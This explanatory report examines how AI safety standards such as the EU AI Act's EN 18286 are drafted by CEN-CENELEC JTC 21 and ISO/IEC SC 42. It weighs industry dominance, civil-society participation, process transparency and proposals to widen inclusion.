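# Inclusiveness, transparency and the naming of responsible people in AI safety standard-setting

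## How AI safety standards are made and whom they bind

AI safety standards are technical specifications meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Expert committees write most of them in private organisations, company forums and government institutes rather than in parliaments. In October 2026, one of these standards became the first to acquire legal effect under the European Union's AI Act. People now disagree about who should sit on the committees and how much of their work outsiders should see. They also disagree about whether the public should know who at an AI company built, tested and approved a dangerous model.

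A standard is a written specification that a recognised body has agreed on. It is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Familiar standards set the size of a sheet of paper or the strength of a bicycle helmet. AI standards deal more with conduct and record-keeping, such as how a company should assess risks, which events a system should log and how a person should be able to overrule the system.

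### The bodies that write them

The committee with the widest reach is SC 42, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run jointly. Its members are countries, each represented by a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France, which appoints the country's experts and casts its vote. SC 42 wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on how an organisation should manage its AI work. The committee's drafts open for ballot or comment in the winter of 2025–26 covered human oversight, certification schemes and human-machine teaming, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

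EU law recognises three private European standards organisations: CEN, CENELEC (for electrical engineering) and ETSI (for telecommunications). CEN and CENELEC work through national bodies. In June 2021 they set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, which is writing the standards for the AI Act. ETSI admits companies as direct members and has concentrated on the security of AI systems.

The IEEE is an American professional association of engineers, and people or companies join its working groups without representing a country. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US government agency. Its AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is voluntary guidance, though it is often called a standard. NIST issued it after public consultation, without a vote of members.

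CEN can adopt an ISO standard whole, and European committees prefer to start from an international text where one fits. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that ISO/IEC 42001 does not fit because its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. The Commission therefore asked for a new standard, which became EN 18286.

### One harmonised standard from request to legal effect

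Since 1985, much of the EU's product-safety law has set out "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that one of the three recognised organisations writes at the Commission's request to support an EU law. The AI Act uses this method for high-risk AI systems, which include AI for hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

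EN 18286 concerns the internal procedures of providers, the companies that put such systems on the market or into service. Article 17 of the Act requires providers to have a quality management system. The draft standard covers design, testing, data, suppliers, later changes to the system and the reporting of serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights the system might affect.

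In May 2023, before the Act had passed, the Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and quality management. The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline, and the Commission issued a new request in June 2025. Sources disagree on the new deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives August 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), which is JTC 21's own presentation to member states, gives August 2026. Most of the standards are late by either date.

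Drafting took place in JTC 21's working group on operational aspects. Experts apply to take part through a national standards body. European Commission officials also attend but cannot vote. In reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, the Commission said seven of its staff were registered with the committee as observers and counsellors. They explain the law to the experts and flag problems early, but do not draft. In February 2025, about a dozen officials also went through all the existing drafts.

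JTC 21's presentation attributed the slow progress to the novelty of the subject, the effort of reaching consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. Commission representatives blamed a shortage of technical expertise. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC told JTC 21 to form a small group of already active experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The working groups would then receive those drafts for information and final comments.

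A finished draft then goes to public enquiry, where outsiders can comment on it. The enquiry on EN 18286 closed on 22 January 2026, though national deadlines could be earlier. Anyone in a CEN-CENELEC member country with a stake in the standard could comment through the national body without belonging to it. By then the Commission had also undertaken to check every draft it had requested before the enquiry stage, to stop texts unfit for legal use from reaching it.

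After the enquiry, the national members normally hold a formal vote. They represent 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye. For the AI Act standards, the boards decided in October 2025 that a draft with a positive enquiry result could skip this vote, and that comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next edition. A flaw that a commenter correctly identified could therefore remain in the text when it acquires legal effect. EN 18286 may not have skipped the vote, because the catalogue record, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), shows a "Formal Approval" vote closing on 11 June 2026.

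CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026 and announced its publication at the end of that month. Any company could then use it as a European standard, but it had no special standing under the AI Act. The Commission still had to assess whether the text reflected the Act's requirements and met the terms of the request. It chose to assess the AI standards with its own staff, although it had relied on outside consultants in other fields. To help with the assessment, a table at the back of each harmonised standard matches its clauses to articles of the law.

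The last step is citation in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette of record. Digital Policy Alert, a database that tracks regulation, dates the citation of EN 18286 to 14 October 2026, through Commission Implementing Decision 2026/2274. The citation gave the standard a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats a provider that follows it as meeting the matching requirements of the Act. In practice, such a provider can point to the standard, and a public authority that disagrees must prove that the provider's quality management system is deficient. Providers that do not follow the standard must themselves show that their systems satisfy Article 17.

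The presumption of conformity reaches only the requirements that the standard covers, so following EN 18286 on quality management gives a company no presumption on cybersecurity. It can also be lost, because a member state or the European Parliament may object to a cited standard, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Providers may demonstrate compliance without using the standard, but this option is probably less useful than it sounds, because it brings more legal risk and more argument with the regulator. The case for scrutinising the committees that write the standards rests partly on this pressure to use them and partly on rulings of the EU's Court of Justice about the legal status of harmonised standards.

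### Where the timetable stands

By late October 2026, EN 18286 was still the only harmonised standard cited under the AI Act. The risk management standard, arguably the centre of the set, was well behind. JTC 21 had hoped to finish that draft by mid-December 2025, after working through more than 400 requests to reconsider earlier decisions on comments. The enquiry version, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), is dated May 2026, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a German comment period from 11 September to 11 November. Approval, assessment and citation come after that. A 2026 list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also shows standards on logging, transparency, human oversight and cybersecurity as under development.

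A private committee's delay in producing the standards has helped to postpone legal obligations. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the Parliament and the Council postponed them through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, citing the late standards as one reason. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by EU safety law. A company that adopts EN 18286 today is therefore preparing for requirements that do not yet bind it.

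### Why other texts govern the most capable models

The standards described so far are for high-risk systems, which the Act defines mostly by their use. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini fall under a separate chapter on general-purpose AI. That chapter has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Harmonised standards could support that chapter too, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any.

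Companies may show that they comply with the EU AI Act by relying on the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, civil society and others. Unlike a cited standard, the Code gives no presumption of conformity, so the burden of proof stays with the company. Although the Code is voluntary, the Act's duties are binding. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

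Much of the detail for these models is in company safety frameworks, in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it tests for, what results would count as alarming and what it will do in response. The Code requires developers of the most capable models to write one, and some US state laws, including California's, require large developers to publish one. Each framework is written by the company it is supposed to restrain. No national body appoints the drafters, and the process includes no public enquiry. Widening the membership of JTC 21 would not change how these frameworks are written.

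### Three separate questions about openness

Calls for "openness" in standard-setting tend to combine several distinct demands, and a standards body can meet one while failing the others. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The group wanted a better balance of interests in the committees, public minutes and working documents, and published affiliations for the experts, meaning the employer, client or funder on whose behalf each expert takes part.

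Inclusiveness is the degree to which those affected by a standard can join the process, be heard and influence the text. JTC 21 does fairly well on attendance. Its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen had about 200 registered participants from 22 European countries, including representatives of consumer groups, trade unions and small firms. But attendance is weak evidence of influence, because a few well-resourced members can still write the text when many others attend.

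Process transparency is public access to the drafts, minutes, votes and membership behind a standard. The same committee is less open in this respect, because its projects are confidential while work is under way. Conversely, a forum of five companies could publish every draft and all its minutes and still admit nobody else.

Personnel disclosure means publishing who did a piece of safety-relevant work, by name, employer, role or interest. Even public minutes can record only that "one delegation" objected. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, the department responsible replied that it neither held nor had access to documents showing them, although its own officials attend the meetings. In late November 2026, the Ombudsman asked the Commission to do more about transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency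 around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### Building, evaluating and signing off

Personnel disclosure can apply inside AI companies as well as to committees. Within a company, it matters what a named person did. Suppose a company is preparing to release a model with enough knowledge of biology to help someone culture a dangerous virus. Such a model is safety-critical, meaning its failure or misuse could cause severe harm, so its testing and release need special care.

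Engineers build a model by choosing the training data, running the training, teaching the model to refuse certain requests and adding filters around it. Evaluating the model means finding out what it can do and how it fails. For example, testers may ask it virology questions, try to talk it out of its refusals and write up what they find. They may be employees or external evaluators, which are people or organisations outside the developer. Sign-off is the recorded decision by which an identifiable person or body approves a model, a safety report or a release, such as when a vice-president or committee reads the testers' findings and authorises the launch.

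Building, testing and approving an AI system are distinct jobs, though the same person can do more than one of them, especially in a small company. A tester who finds nothing alarming has not approved the release. An engineer who repairs a filter after a failed test is doing building work, whichever team she belongs to. If a launch goes ahead on its scheduled date because nobody objected, perhaps nobody approved it.

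The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) analyses these responsibilities. They are ongoing duties, unlike the single act of signing off a release. The risk owner might approve the release or only advise the person who does. Companies must describe the allocation in their safety frameworks, but they can do so completely by job title, without naming anyone.

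## Who takes part, who is heard and who votes

Inclusiveness in a standards committee has four parts: a right to join, the means to attend, influence on the text and a vote on the result. Participants often have only some of these. A trade union's expert can attend every meeting of a working group and contribute text to a draft, but have no vote on it. A small country's standards body can vote on every draft but may have nobody at the meetings where drafts are written. A university researcher may be able to join without a fee but still have to find money for travel and accommodation.

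### What the rules ask for

The most widely accepted rules for setting standards come from the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose agreements push governments to base their technical regulations on international standards. In 2000 a WTO committee set out six principles for the bodies that write those standards. These bodies should give notice of new work and leave time for comments (transparency), and admit the relevant bodies of all WTO members without discrimination (openness). They should give every member a meaningful chance to contribute, through a procedure that favours no particular supplier, country or region (impartiality and consensus). Their standards should meet real regulatory and market needs (effectiveness and relevance) and avoid duplicating or contradicting one another (coherence). They should also help developing countries take part (development dimension). The European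 standards organisations follow the same principles, as Gornet notes in *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), a doctoral thesis on European AI regulation.

The openness principle is about countries and sets no rule on whom a national body sends, so a committee of forty delegations could satisfy it even if software companies staffed them all.

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which accredits standards developers in the United States, requires them to sort the members of the voting group into interest categories, typically producers, users and general interest, and to seek members from each. ANSI's traditional benchmark is that no category should hold more than a third of the seats for a safety standard, or a majority for other standards. A separate rule forbids domination by any one category, person or organisation. ANSI also runs the secretariat of SC 42, the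 international AI committee, but its balance rule covers American national standards, not ISO's.

EU law sets no such ceiling. The Commission's request for AI standards requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have "facilitated an appropriate representation and effective participation" of those concerned, but does not specify an appropriate proportion.

### Seats without votes

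The EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation gives some groups a guaranteed seat. Its Annex III sets the criteria for four EU-funded bodies, known as the Annex III organisations. They represent small firms (Small Business Standards), consumers (ANEC), environmental groups (ECOS) and workers (ETUC).

CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a presentation for committee officers, sets out these organizations' rights. They may join any technical committee as observers and any working group as experts. In a working group they see the same documents as everyone else and can propose text. They may comment on a draft during the public enquiry and the formal vote. They can also submit a favourable or unfavourable "opinion", which all the voters see while the ballot is open but which does not count towards the result.

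In its slides for that presentation, ETUC calls the right of opinion "nice to have" but with "limited teeth", and it rarely uses it. To affect a vote, ETUC would have to work through the 34 national bodies, and it does not have enough experts to send one to each. It has 3.6 full-time posts for all its standards work and between 14 and 17 active experts, who cover subjects from hairdressers' gloves to wind turbines. Before joining a committee, it considers whether it can stay for several years.

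The October 2025 decision to let AI drafts skip the formal vote could weaken these rights a little further. The Annex III organisations can normally give an opinion at two stages, but only at one if a draft goes straight from enquiry to publication.

Organisations representing small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment have more influence in the working groups than in ballots. Small Business Standards convenes the group that drafts the risk management and quality management standards, and a convenor judges when the group has reached consensus. ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. ECOS mostly follows the work from a distance. The text is largely settled by the time of a ballot, so an influential role in a working group may be worth more than a vote, though it takes much more time because it requires attending every week.

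### Who casts the votes

Each national standards body has a "mirror committee" of people from its country, which agrees on how the country will vote. The head of delegation then takes that position to the European meeting. Each country has one vote in the international committee, while CEN and CENELEC give larger countries' votes more weight.

A few national bodies publish the membership of their mirror committees. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, went through the lists for *Bias baked in*, published in January 2025. More than half of the French committee came from industry, 18% were academics and researchers, and 4% came from civil society. Two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. The Dutch committee had 30 industry members out of 52, and the electronics company Philips had more branches represented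 on it than there were civil society organisations.

A company with offices in several countries can join several of these committees, while a small firm or a charity can usually join only one. Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation must keep to the agreed national position, which limits what an employer can gain from the post. But one of Gornet's interviewees explained that heads have to improvise when debates drift from the prepared agenda.

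Governments could do more to bring small firms, societal groups and academics into the national committees. In a survey for the European Commission's *Workstream 3 NSBs peer-review* (2024), eight of the 14 member states that answered had no office or contact person to help these groups take part.

### Counting JTC 21

JTC 21 has more than 300 experts, according to CEN, but it is hard to find out how many come from industry. The committee's online platform lists each expert with the national body that appointed them, but not their employer. Three attempts to work out industry's share by other means have produced conflicting results.

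Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added others whom colleagues' posts or conference biographies described as members. It found 143 people, of whom 54 were from corporations, 24 from consultancies, 23 from academia and think tanks, 13 from civil society and 29 from outside these groups. Corporations and consultancies together accounted for 55%.

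The group acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it could not confirm every claim of membership. There is probably some bias in who mentions the committee online, although the group saw no reason to expect any. Gornet's interviewees described consultants who sell their knowledge of standards, and registered members who advertise a role on social media without ever having done any drafting. Such people are easier to find on LinkedIn than a civil servant with no profile.

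The European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the committee's experts. This is the committee's own figure, from a survey that its inclusiveness task group ran from 14 to 31 March 2025 (ETUC, 2025). The group asked members and experts about their nationality, their gender and the interests they represented. The Commission gave no response rate and no figure for any single category, and the full results are on the committee's internal platform. People who care about inclusiveness were probably more likely to respond than employees who registered only to read the emails and brief a manager.

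The word "independents" is a larger problem. A self-employed consultant could fairly choose that label, whereas Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with business because their clients might be companies. This choice could reverse the result. If none of the 29 people outside the campaign group's four categories works for a business, which is a generous assumption, then 65 of the 143 people it counted (45%) are outside business. Counting seven of the 24 consultants as independent would raise that share above half, and counting all 24 would raise it to 62%. Without the generous assumption, reclassifying the consultants might not be enough to produce a majority.

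Gornet made a third count, using the list of 218 people registered in the working group on "foundational and societal aspects", which she could see as a member. She looked up each person's employer and classed three in four as private sector, a category that included everyone outside government and universities, and so also consumer groups, trade unions, think tanks and the staff of standards bodies. Large companies, including the big technology firms, accounted for almost a third. Her count starts from a complete list, but it covers only one of five working groups and gives each person only one affiliation. Countries were also unevenly represented, with 49 of the 218 people from France and nearly half from France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Italy together.

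The Commission has taken both positions on whether industry holds the majority. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants", but also said that the Commission had no official figures, so this was presumably an impression. The questionnaire that suggested otherwise went out two months later, and the committee is unlikely to have changed that much by then. More likely, the two statements categorise participants differently, or the people who answered the survey were not typical.

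On this evidence, business probably has a majority of the registered experts if consultants count as business, but may not otherwise. The European Ombudsman's inquiry did not produce a public count. In April 2026 the Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* mentioned the committee's composition among the complainant's concerns that still needed attention. The November decision found no maladministration, according to the Ombudsman's summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), which also noted that the Commission was working to increase civil society's participation.

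### Twenty experts and fourteen employers

A hypothetical working group shows why the missing employer information matters. Suppose the group has 20 experts from 12 countries, and no country has sent more than two. Seven of the experts, each from a different country, work for the same firm. The other 13 all have different employers.

| What one counts | The firm's share |
|---|---|
| People | 7 of 20 (35%) |
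| Delegations with an employee of the firm | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Employers | 1 of 14 (7%) |

The committee brings together 14 organisations, and the firm is only one of them, but it has representatives in most of the delegations.

The firm's share of people is the one to compare with ANSI's benchmark. A ceiling of one third would allow all producers together six of the 20 seats, and this firm alone has seven. Its share of delegations matters more for decisions by consensus. Gornet's interviewees said that consensus in practice means roughly two thirds of countries in favour and no sustained, reasoned opposition, though she stresses that the threshold varies with the context. Two thirds of 12 is eight, so five unwilling delegations could stop a proposal, and the firm has an employee in seven. Those employees may not be able to persuade five delegations, because each delegation has a national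 position and perhaps a second member who disagrees.

Experts at JTC 21's plenary meetings need to show only their names and countries, not their employers. If an attendance sheet lists 20 people from 12 countries, a reader cannot tell from it whether they work for 20 different employers or fewer.

Employers' names would not always be enough either. Suppose three of the seven are consultants whom the firm pays, and they list their consultancy as their employer. The firm then appears to have four people out of 20, well under a third. To check the balance, one would also need to know who the consultants' clients are.

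### What the experts describe

Something close to the invented case seems to have happened. Gornet and Herman interviewed 16 JTC 21 experts between April and October 2024 and first published the work in *A peek into European standards making for AI* (2024). An academic told them about presenting a proposal and seeing seven people raise their hands within ten seconds, all to object. The seven came from different countries but worked for the same company under the same team leader.

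Corporate Europe Observatory quotes an anonymous expert who told a very similar story, in which people from seven countries turned out to share a line manager. The two accounts may come from the same person, so they should not count as two pieces of evidence. There is stronger evidence for the practice itself than for the figure of seven countries. Two more of Gornet's interviewees reported similar behaviour. Camille Dornier, who followed the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said on the record that she had seen experts from one company, sitting in different national seats, defend each other's comments.

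Other interviewees said that a company can hold up a draft with fewer than seven people. One said that a single expert can keep the discussion of one paragraph going for three hours, until the others lose patience and leave, because nobody has the authority to end it. Computer scientists seem especially likely to give up.

The number of people who do the work is far smaller than any of the membership figures. One interviewee estimated that about fifteen were active across all the working groups. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Chiara Giovannini & Liz Coll, ANEC*, ANEC's representatives also describe a drop in participation from the plenaries to the working groups. A balanced register of 300 people would not help much if, say, twelve of the fifteen active participants came from companies.

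Staying among the active few takes time. Gornet's interviewees reported workloads from two hours a week to a full-time job. For those who tried to follow everything, meetings alone could take 11 hours a week, and some had attended two online meetings at once on two computers. Newcomers have to learn the acronyms, the stages of a draft and a house style with rules on commas, and search through hundreds of poorly sorted documents. An expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months to get access to the documents.

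Company employees generally do standards work in paid hours, often with colleagues to share it. Academics often do it on top of their normal work. Standards do not carry their authors' names, so the work brings academics little credit at universities that reward published papers. Some told Gornet that they were putting their careers at risk. *Generative AI and international standardization* describes the same imbalance between civil society experts, who have to find time and travel money, and full-time standards professionals, who know the procedures and can more easily advance their employer's agenda.

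Experienced industry experts disagreed that the system was at fault. They said that the procedures had matured over many years and that the trouble came from people who did not follow them. One interviewee said that civil society members knew less about the technical questions and defended their interests strongly, which slowed consensus.

These interviews are good evidence of the kinds of obstacles people meet but much weaker evidence of how common each one is. Ten of the 16 experts had registered through the French standards body. Gornet, who took part in the committee herself, suspected that many interviewees were using her to promote their positions.

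### The international committee

Most of these barriers are higher in SC 42, whose texts JTC 21 often takes as a starting point. Annex III organisations have no automatic right to join ISO committees. Meetings may be on another continent, or online in the middle of the European night.

Poorer countries have the same formal voting power as richer ones, so Rwanda's vote counts as much as that of the United States. To use its vote well, a country needs a national standards body with staff, local experts with time to read drafts, and money for travel. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, describes participation in AI standards as skewed, with civil society groups, small firms and many delegations from the Global South underrepresented. Membership lists are a poor measure of this gap because a country can belong to a committee for years without sending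 anyone.

The attendance figures that researchers cite for ISO come from a 2004 study, which found that industry and consultants made up half of the participants, academics and researchers less than a tenth, and non-governmental organisations 3%. A large share of participants came from Western Europe, and almost half came from elsewhere, particularly Asia and North America. These figures cover ISO as a whole and predate SC 42 by more than a decade, so they are not evidence of who writes AI standards now. People who had worked in both AI committees, SC 42 and JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that SC 42 was much less diverse.

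### Whether industry should predominate

The Commission defends industry's large role by arguing that turning a legal requirement into a technical specification takes highly technical people with industrial experience, and that companies are the main users of the result. In its January 2025 letter, it called the industry majority a "functional feature" of standards. An industry expert whom Gornet interviewed added that companies supply most of the labour. If they sent fewer people, the drafts might take longer. The Commission also rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules it uses for its own expert groups, because those rules would exclude the companies that make AI systems.

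The argument from expertise is strong for subjects like event logging, where someone who has never run a large system may ask for the impossible. It is weaker for the questions of value that the AI Act also leaves to standards, such as how much risk to someone's rights is acceptable, because an engineer at a software company has no special authority on them. Companies also don't always send engineers. One interviewee from a large company said its representatives worked full time on standards and were not in-depth specialists in the technical subjects. Meanwhile, some of the people asking for more technical detail in the drafts were academic computer scientists.

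The history of ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that a narrow committee can miss problems with how a standard defines risk. The standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act addresses risk to health, safety and fundamental rights. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO's definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit. The expert also said that nobody in SC 42 challenged the definition until the question came up in JTC 21. The dispute over whether to use ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the European quality management standard by more than a year.

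Companies may also have reasons to want a weak standard or none. Telephone makers need common standards because a phone that cannot call other phones is useless, as one of Gornet's interviewees pointed out, but most AI systems work well alone. Several interviewees accused large companies of removing firm requirements from drafts or dragging out the discussion. Not every vague clause should be read this way, because some civil society experts also preferred general requirements. They did not want a private committee to set numerical limits on discrimination. Another interviewee feared that precise but badly chosen rules could ruin companies.

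"Industry" is also too broad a category for this argument. Small firms often want specific instructions because they cannot afford lawyers to interpret general ones, and they may gain most from a clear harmonised standard. A large company can pay to demonstrate compliance another way. The case for industrial expertise would support a committee with many engineers from hospitals, banks, small software firms and large AI developers, but it gives much less support to one where four multinationals hold the same number of seats. The Commission's figures cannot show which kind of committee JTC 21 more closely resembles.

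## Ways to widen participation

People who struggle to influence AI standards face several obstacles, and removing one may leave the others in place. A training course can teach a newcomer how to read a draft, but she still needs a free morning every week to discuss it. The EU has mostly tried to address the lack of funding.

### Grants and fellowships

The EU funds the four Annex III organisations through operating grants, which cover running costs such as salaries and rent, and action grants, which pay for a defined project. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission gave yearly averages of €1.37 million for ANEC (consumers), €833,000 for ECOS (the environment) and €366,000 for ETUC (workers) in operating grants. Small Business Standards (SBS) received €1.65 million in action grants. The total is about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, and AI is a small part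 of that work. If ETUC spent its whole grant on its 3.6 full-time standards posts, it would have about €100,000 for each and nothing left for its experts' travel.

The grants seem to keep these organisations involved in standard-setting. According to the European Commission, a 2025 evaluation of the standardisation regulation found that EU funding offset most of their costs. Funding grew between 2015 and 2023, and the organisations took part in more technical discussions. But their workload also grew, because the EU kept passing laws that rely on standards, so the extra money may have paid for more meetings without giving them more influence in each one. The evaluation also found that long projects, travel costs and a lack of people with the right skills held them back.

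Funding goes to European umbrella organisations, although national standards bodies hold the votes. ANEC considers consumer representation limited in many national committees, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. ECOS wrote *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025) with CEN, CENELEC and others for a Commission forum. It recommends that governments pay civil society groups and small firms to take part at national level, where they could help to decide how a country votes.

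StandICT, an EU-funded fellowship programme, pays individuals to work on digital standards. Fellows can sit in national delegations, so the money can reach people who shape a country's position. The programme is open to many kinds of standards specialists, including consultants and people from small firms, so it does not by itself change the balance between business and everyone else. Nobody seems to have measured whether its fellows changed the text of an AI standard.

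### Learning how the committee works

JTC 21 set up a task group on inclusiveness in January 2023, after SBS and ETUC suggested it. It meets monthly under an ETUC chair, and ANEC later supplied a co-chair. Some civil society organisations, a few industry representatives and the Commission also take part.

The group's main product is a newsletter that explains, in fairly plain language, which drafts are open for comment and when. It had just over 100 subscribers in 2024, according to CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization*, and about 500 by the time the Commission replied to the Ombudsman. The newsletter is probably the easiest way for outsiders to follow the committee. It makes them more aware of the work and saves them a little time, because they don't have to search the committee's own files. They still can't read the drafts, which remain confidential until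 the public enquiry.

The group also planned performance indicators that would let each working group check how inclusive it was. After its March 2025 survey of the committee's members, it presented several further proposals at the November plenary in Copenhagen. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that these proposals were on the committee's online platform, which only registered users can open. The people the measures are meant to help therefore cannot easily find out what was proposed.

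Training has come late. In December 2025, ETUC reported that AFNOR, the French standards body, was preparing EU-funded courses for current and prospective members of JTC 21 and was still asking people what obstacles they had met. The committee was then four and a half years old, and its first draft for the AI Act was already at public enquiry. ANEC had started earlier on a smaller scale. At a webinar in October 2025, it presented a checklist for judging whether an AI standard protects fundamental rights and worked through a case about financial services. Such training helps lawyers and consumer advocates who know the subject but have never commented on a standard.

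Leadership posts address influence more directly. SBS convenes the working group on operational aspects, and ANEC started a task force on AI and consumers in April 2025. A convenor is supposed to be neutral and cannot simply write her organisation's preferences into a draft, but she runs the meetings and can make sure a lone objector is heard. The group SBS convenes agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286 in October 2025, but its risk management standard is badly delayed, so its record does not show whether such leadership speeds up or slows down a group's work.

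### Access to the international committees

European rights lose much of their value when the drafting moves to ISO or IEC. An Annex III organisation must then apply to each committee separately for "liaison" status, which allows it to comment but not to vote. The committee's national members vote on the application, and the rules set no deadline for handling it. ECOS reports that some committees have rejected applications from ECOS, ETUC and SBS, and that others took so long the applicant risked missing the chance to comment.

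When a European committee follows an international draft in parallel, the Annex III organisations can submit comments during the European enquiry, but they cannot attend the ISO or IEC meeting that decides how to handle those comments. ISO leads the drafting of the AI Act's standard on event logging, for example, so if ANEC asked for logs to record more about the people a system affects, it would depend on someone else at the meeting to defend the request.

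SC 42, the international AI committee, held its October 2025 plenary in Sydney. ETUC reported that none of the contributors to the inclusiveness newsletter could attend in person, so they had to work out what mattered to civil society from the meeting documents. ECOS cites a 2024 internal ISO assessment which found that consumer interests account for less than 1% of the participants recorded in ISO's technical bodies. This figure covers all subjects, and the share in SC 42 could be higher or lower.

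European national bodies often abstain when an Annex III organisation applies for liaison status. ECOS recommends that they vote in favour instead, which would take almost no effort. CEN and CENELEC could also tell these organisations early when an international committee will be doing the work on an EU request, so that they have time to apply. Giving the organisations access to more documents would be another easy improvement. They can read online the European standards that a draft cites, but not the international ones, even after CEN or CENELEC has adopted them.

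### The Ada Lovelace Institute's proposals

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI and society, examined these problems in *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), before the AI Act became law. The paper drew on interviews with JTC 21 experts and civil society groups. The sample was small, partly because the committee's membership was not public and the researchers had trouble finding people to interview. At the workshop for civil society organisations, few participants felt confident enough to contribute much.

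The institute proposed that the EU give more kinds of organisation a funded seat under Annex III, award more StandICT grants to people from civil society, and create or fund a central hub to help subject experts contribute. The Annex III categories have not changed since. Human rights groups have found other ways to participate. Equinet, a network of equality bodies, and the 5Rights Foundation, which works on children's rights online, both take part in JTC 21, and the non-profit SaferAI has sent people through national delegations. The inclusiveness task group does some of the work a hub would do, but it can hardly do all of it with volunteers and a newsletter.

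The institute doubted that wider participation would be enough, because admitting more charities does not give a committee the authority to settle questions about people's rights. It therefore suggested that the Commission use its power under the AI Act to write "common specifications", technical rules that the Commission adopts itself, for questions the standards left open. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use this power but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

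The institute also hoped that an AI benchmarking institute would take up questions that JTC 21 avoided. The final Act only requires the Commission to work with the relevant organisations to encourage the development of benchmarks.

Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum would go further than the institute. According to the record of a March hearing at the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, he said that the standards system put up financial barriers for civil society and accessibility barriers for disabled people (EESC, 2026). He argued that the EU should stop outsourcing harmonised standards to that system and have an accountable body with balanced representation develop them instead. This would change who holds voting power, which grants and training do not, but the EU would have to find the technical experts whom companies now supply at their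 own expense.

The EU has already changed the voting rules once, though for a different purpose. A 2022 amendment allowed only national standards bodies to make the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests. It was aimed mainly at ETSI, where companies are direct members and large ones had more votes. The change reduced the formal power of companies without giving any to consumer groups or trade unions.

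### Three other ways to draft a text

Some AI safety rules are written outside committees of national delegations. Examples are the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the frameworks of the US agency NIST and the papers of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

| | Who may take part | Who writes the text | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTC 21 | Experts appointed by national bodies, Annex III organisations and some partner organisations | Project leaders and working groups | National bodies, then the Commission on citation |
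| Code of Practice | Applicants to an open call | Independent chairs and vice-chairs | The chairs on the text, the Commission and member states on its adequacy |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Anyone, by sending comments | NIST staff | NIST |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies and people they invite | Forum staff and members' experts | The Forum and its members |

The Commission's AI Office opened a call for participants in the Code of Practice in July 2024, and about a thousand people joined, including academics and representatives of civil society groups, copyright holders and AI companies. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups and write the text. The chairs published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025, took comments on each, and published the final version in July 2025. The Commission and the member states then judged the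 Code adequate, and each company decided whether to sign. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

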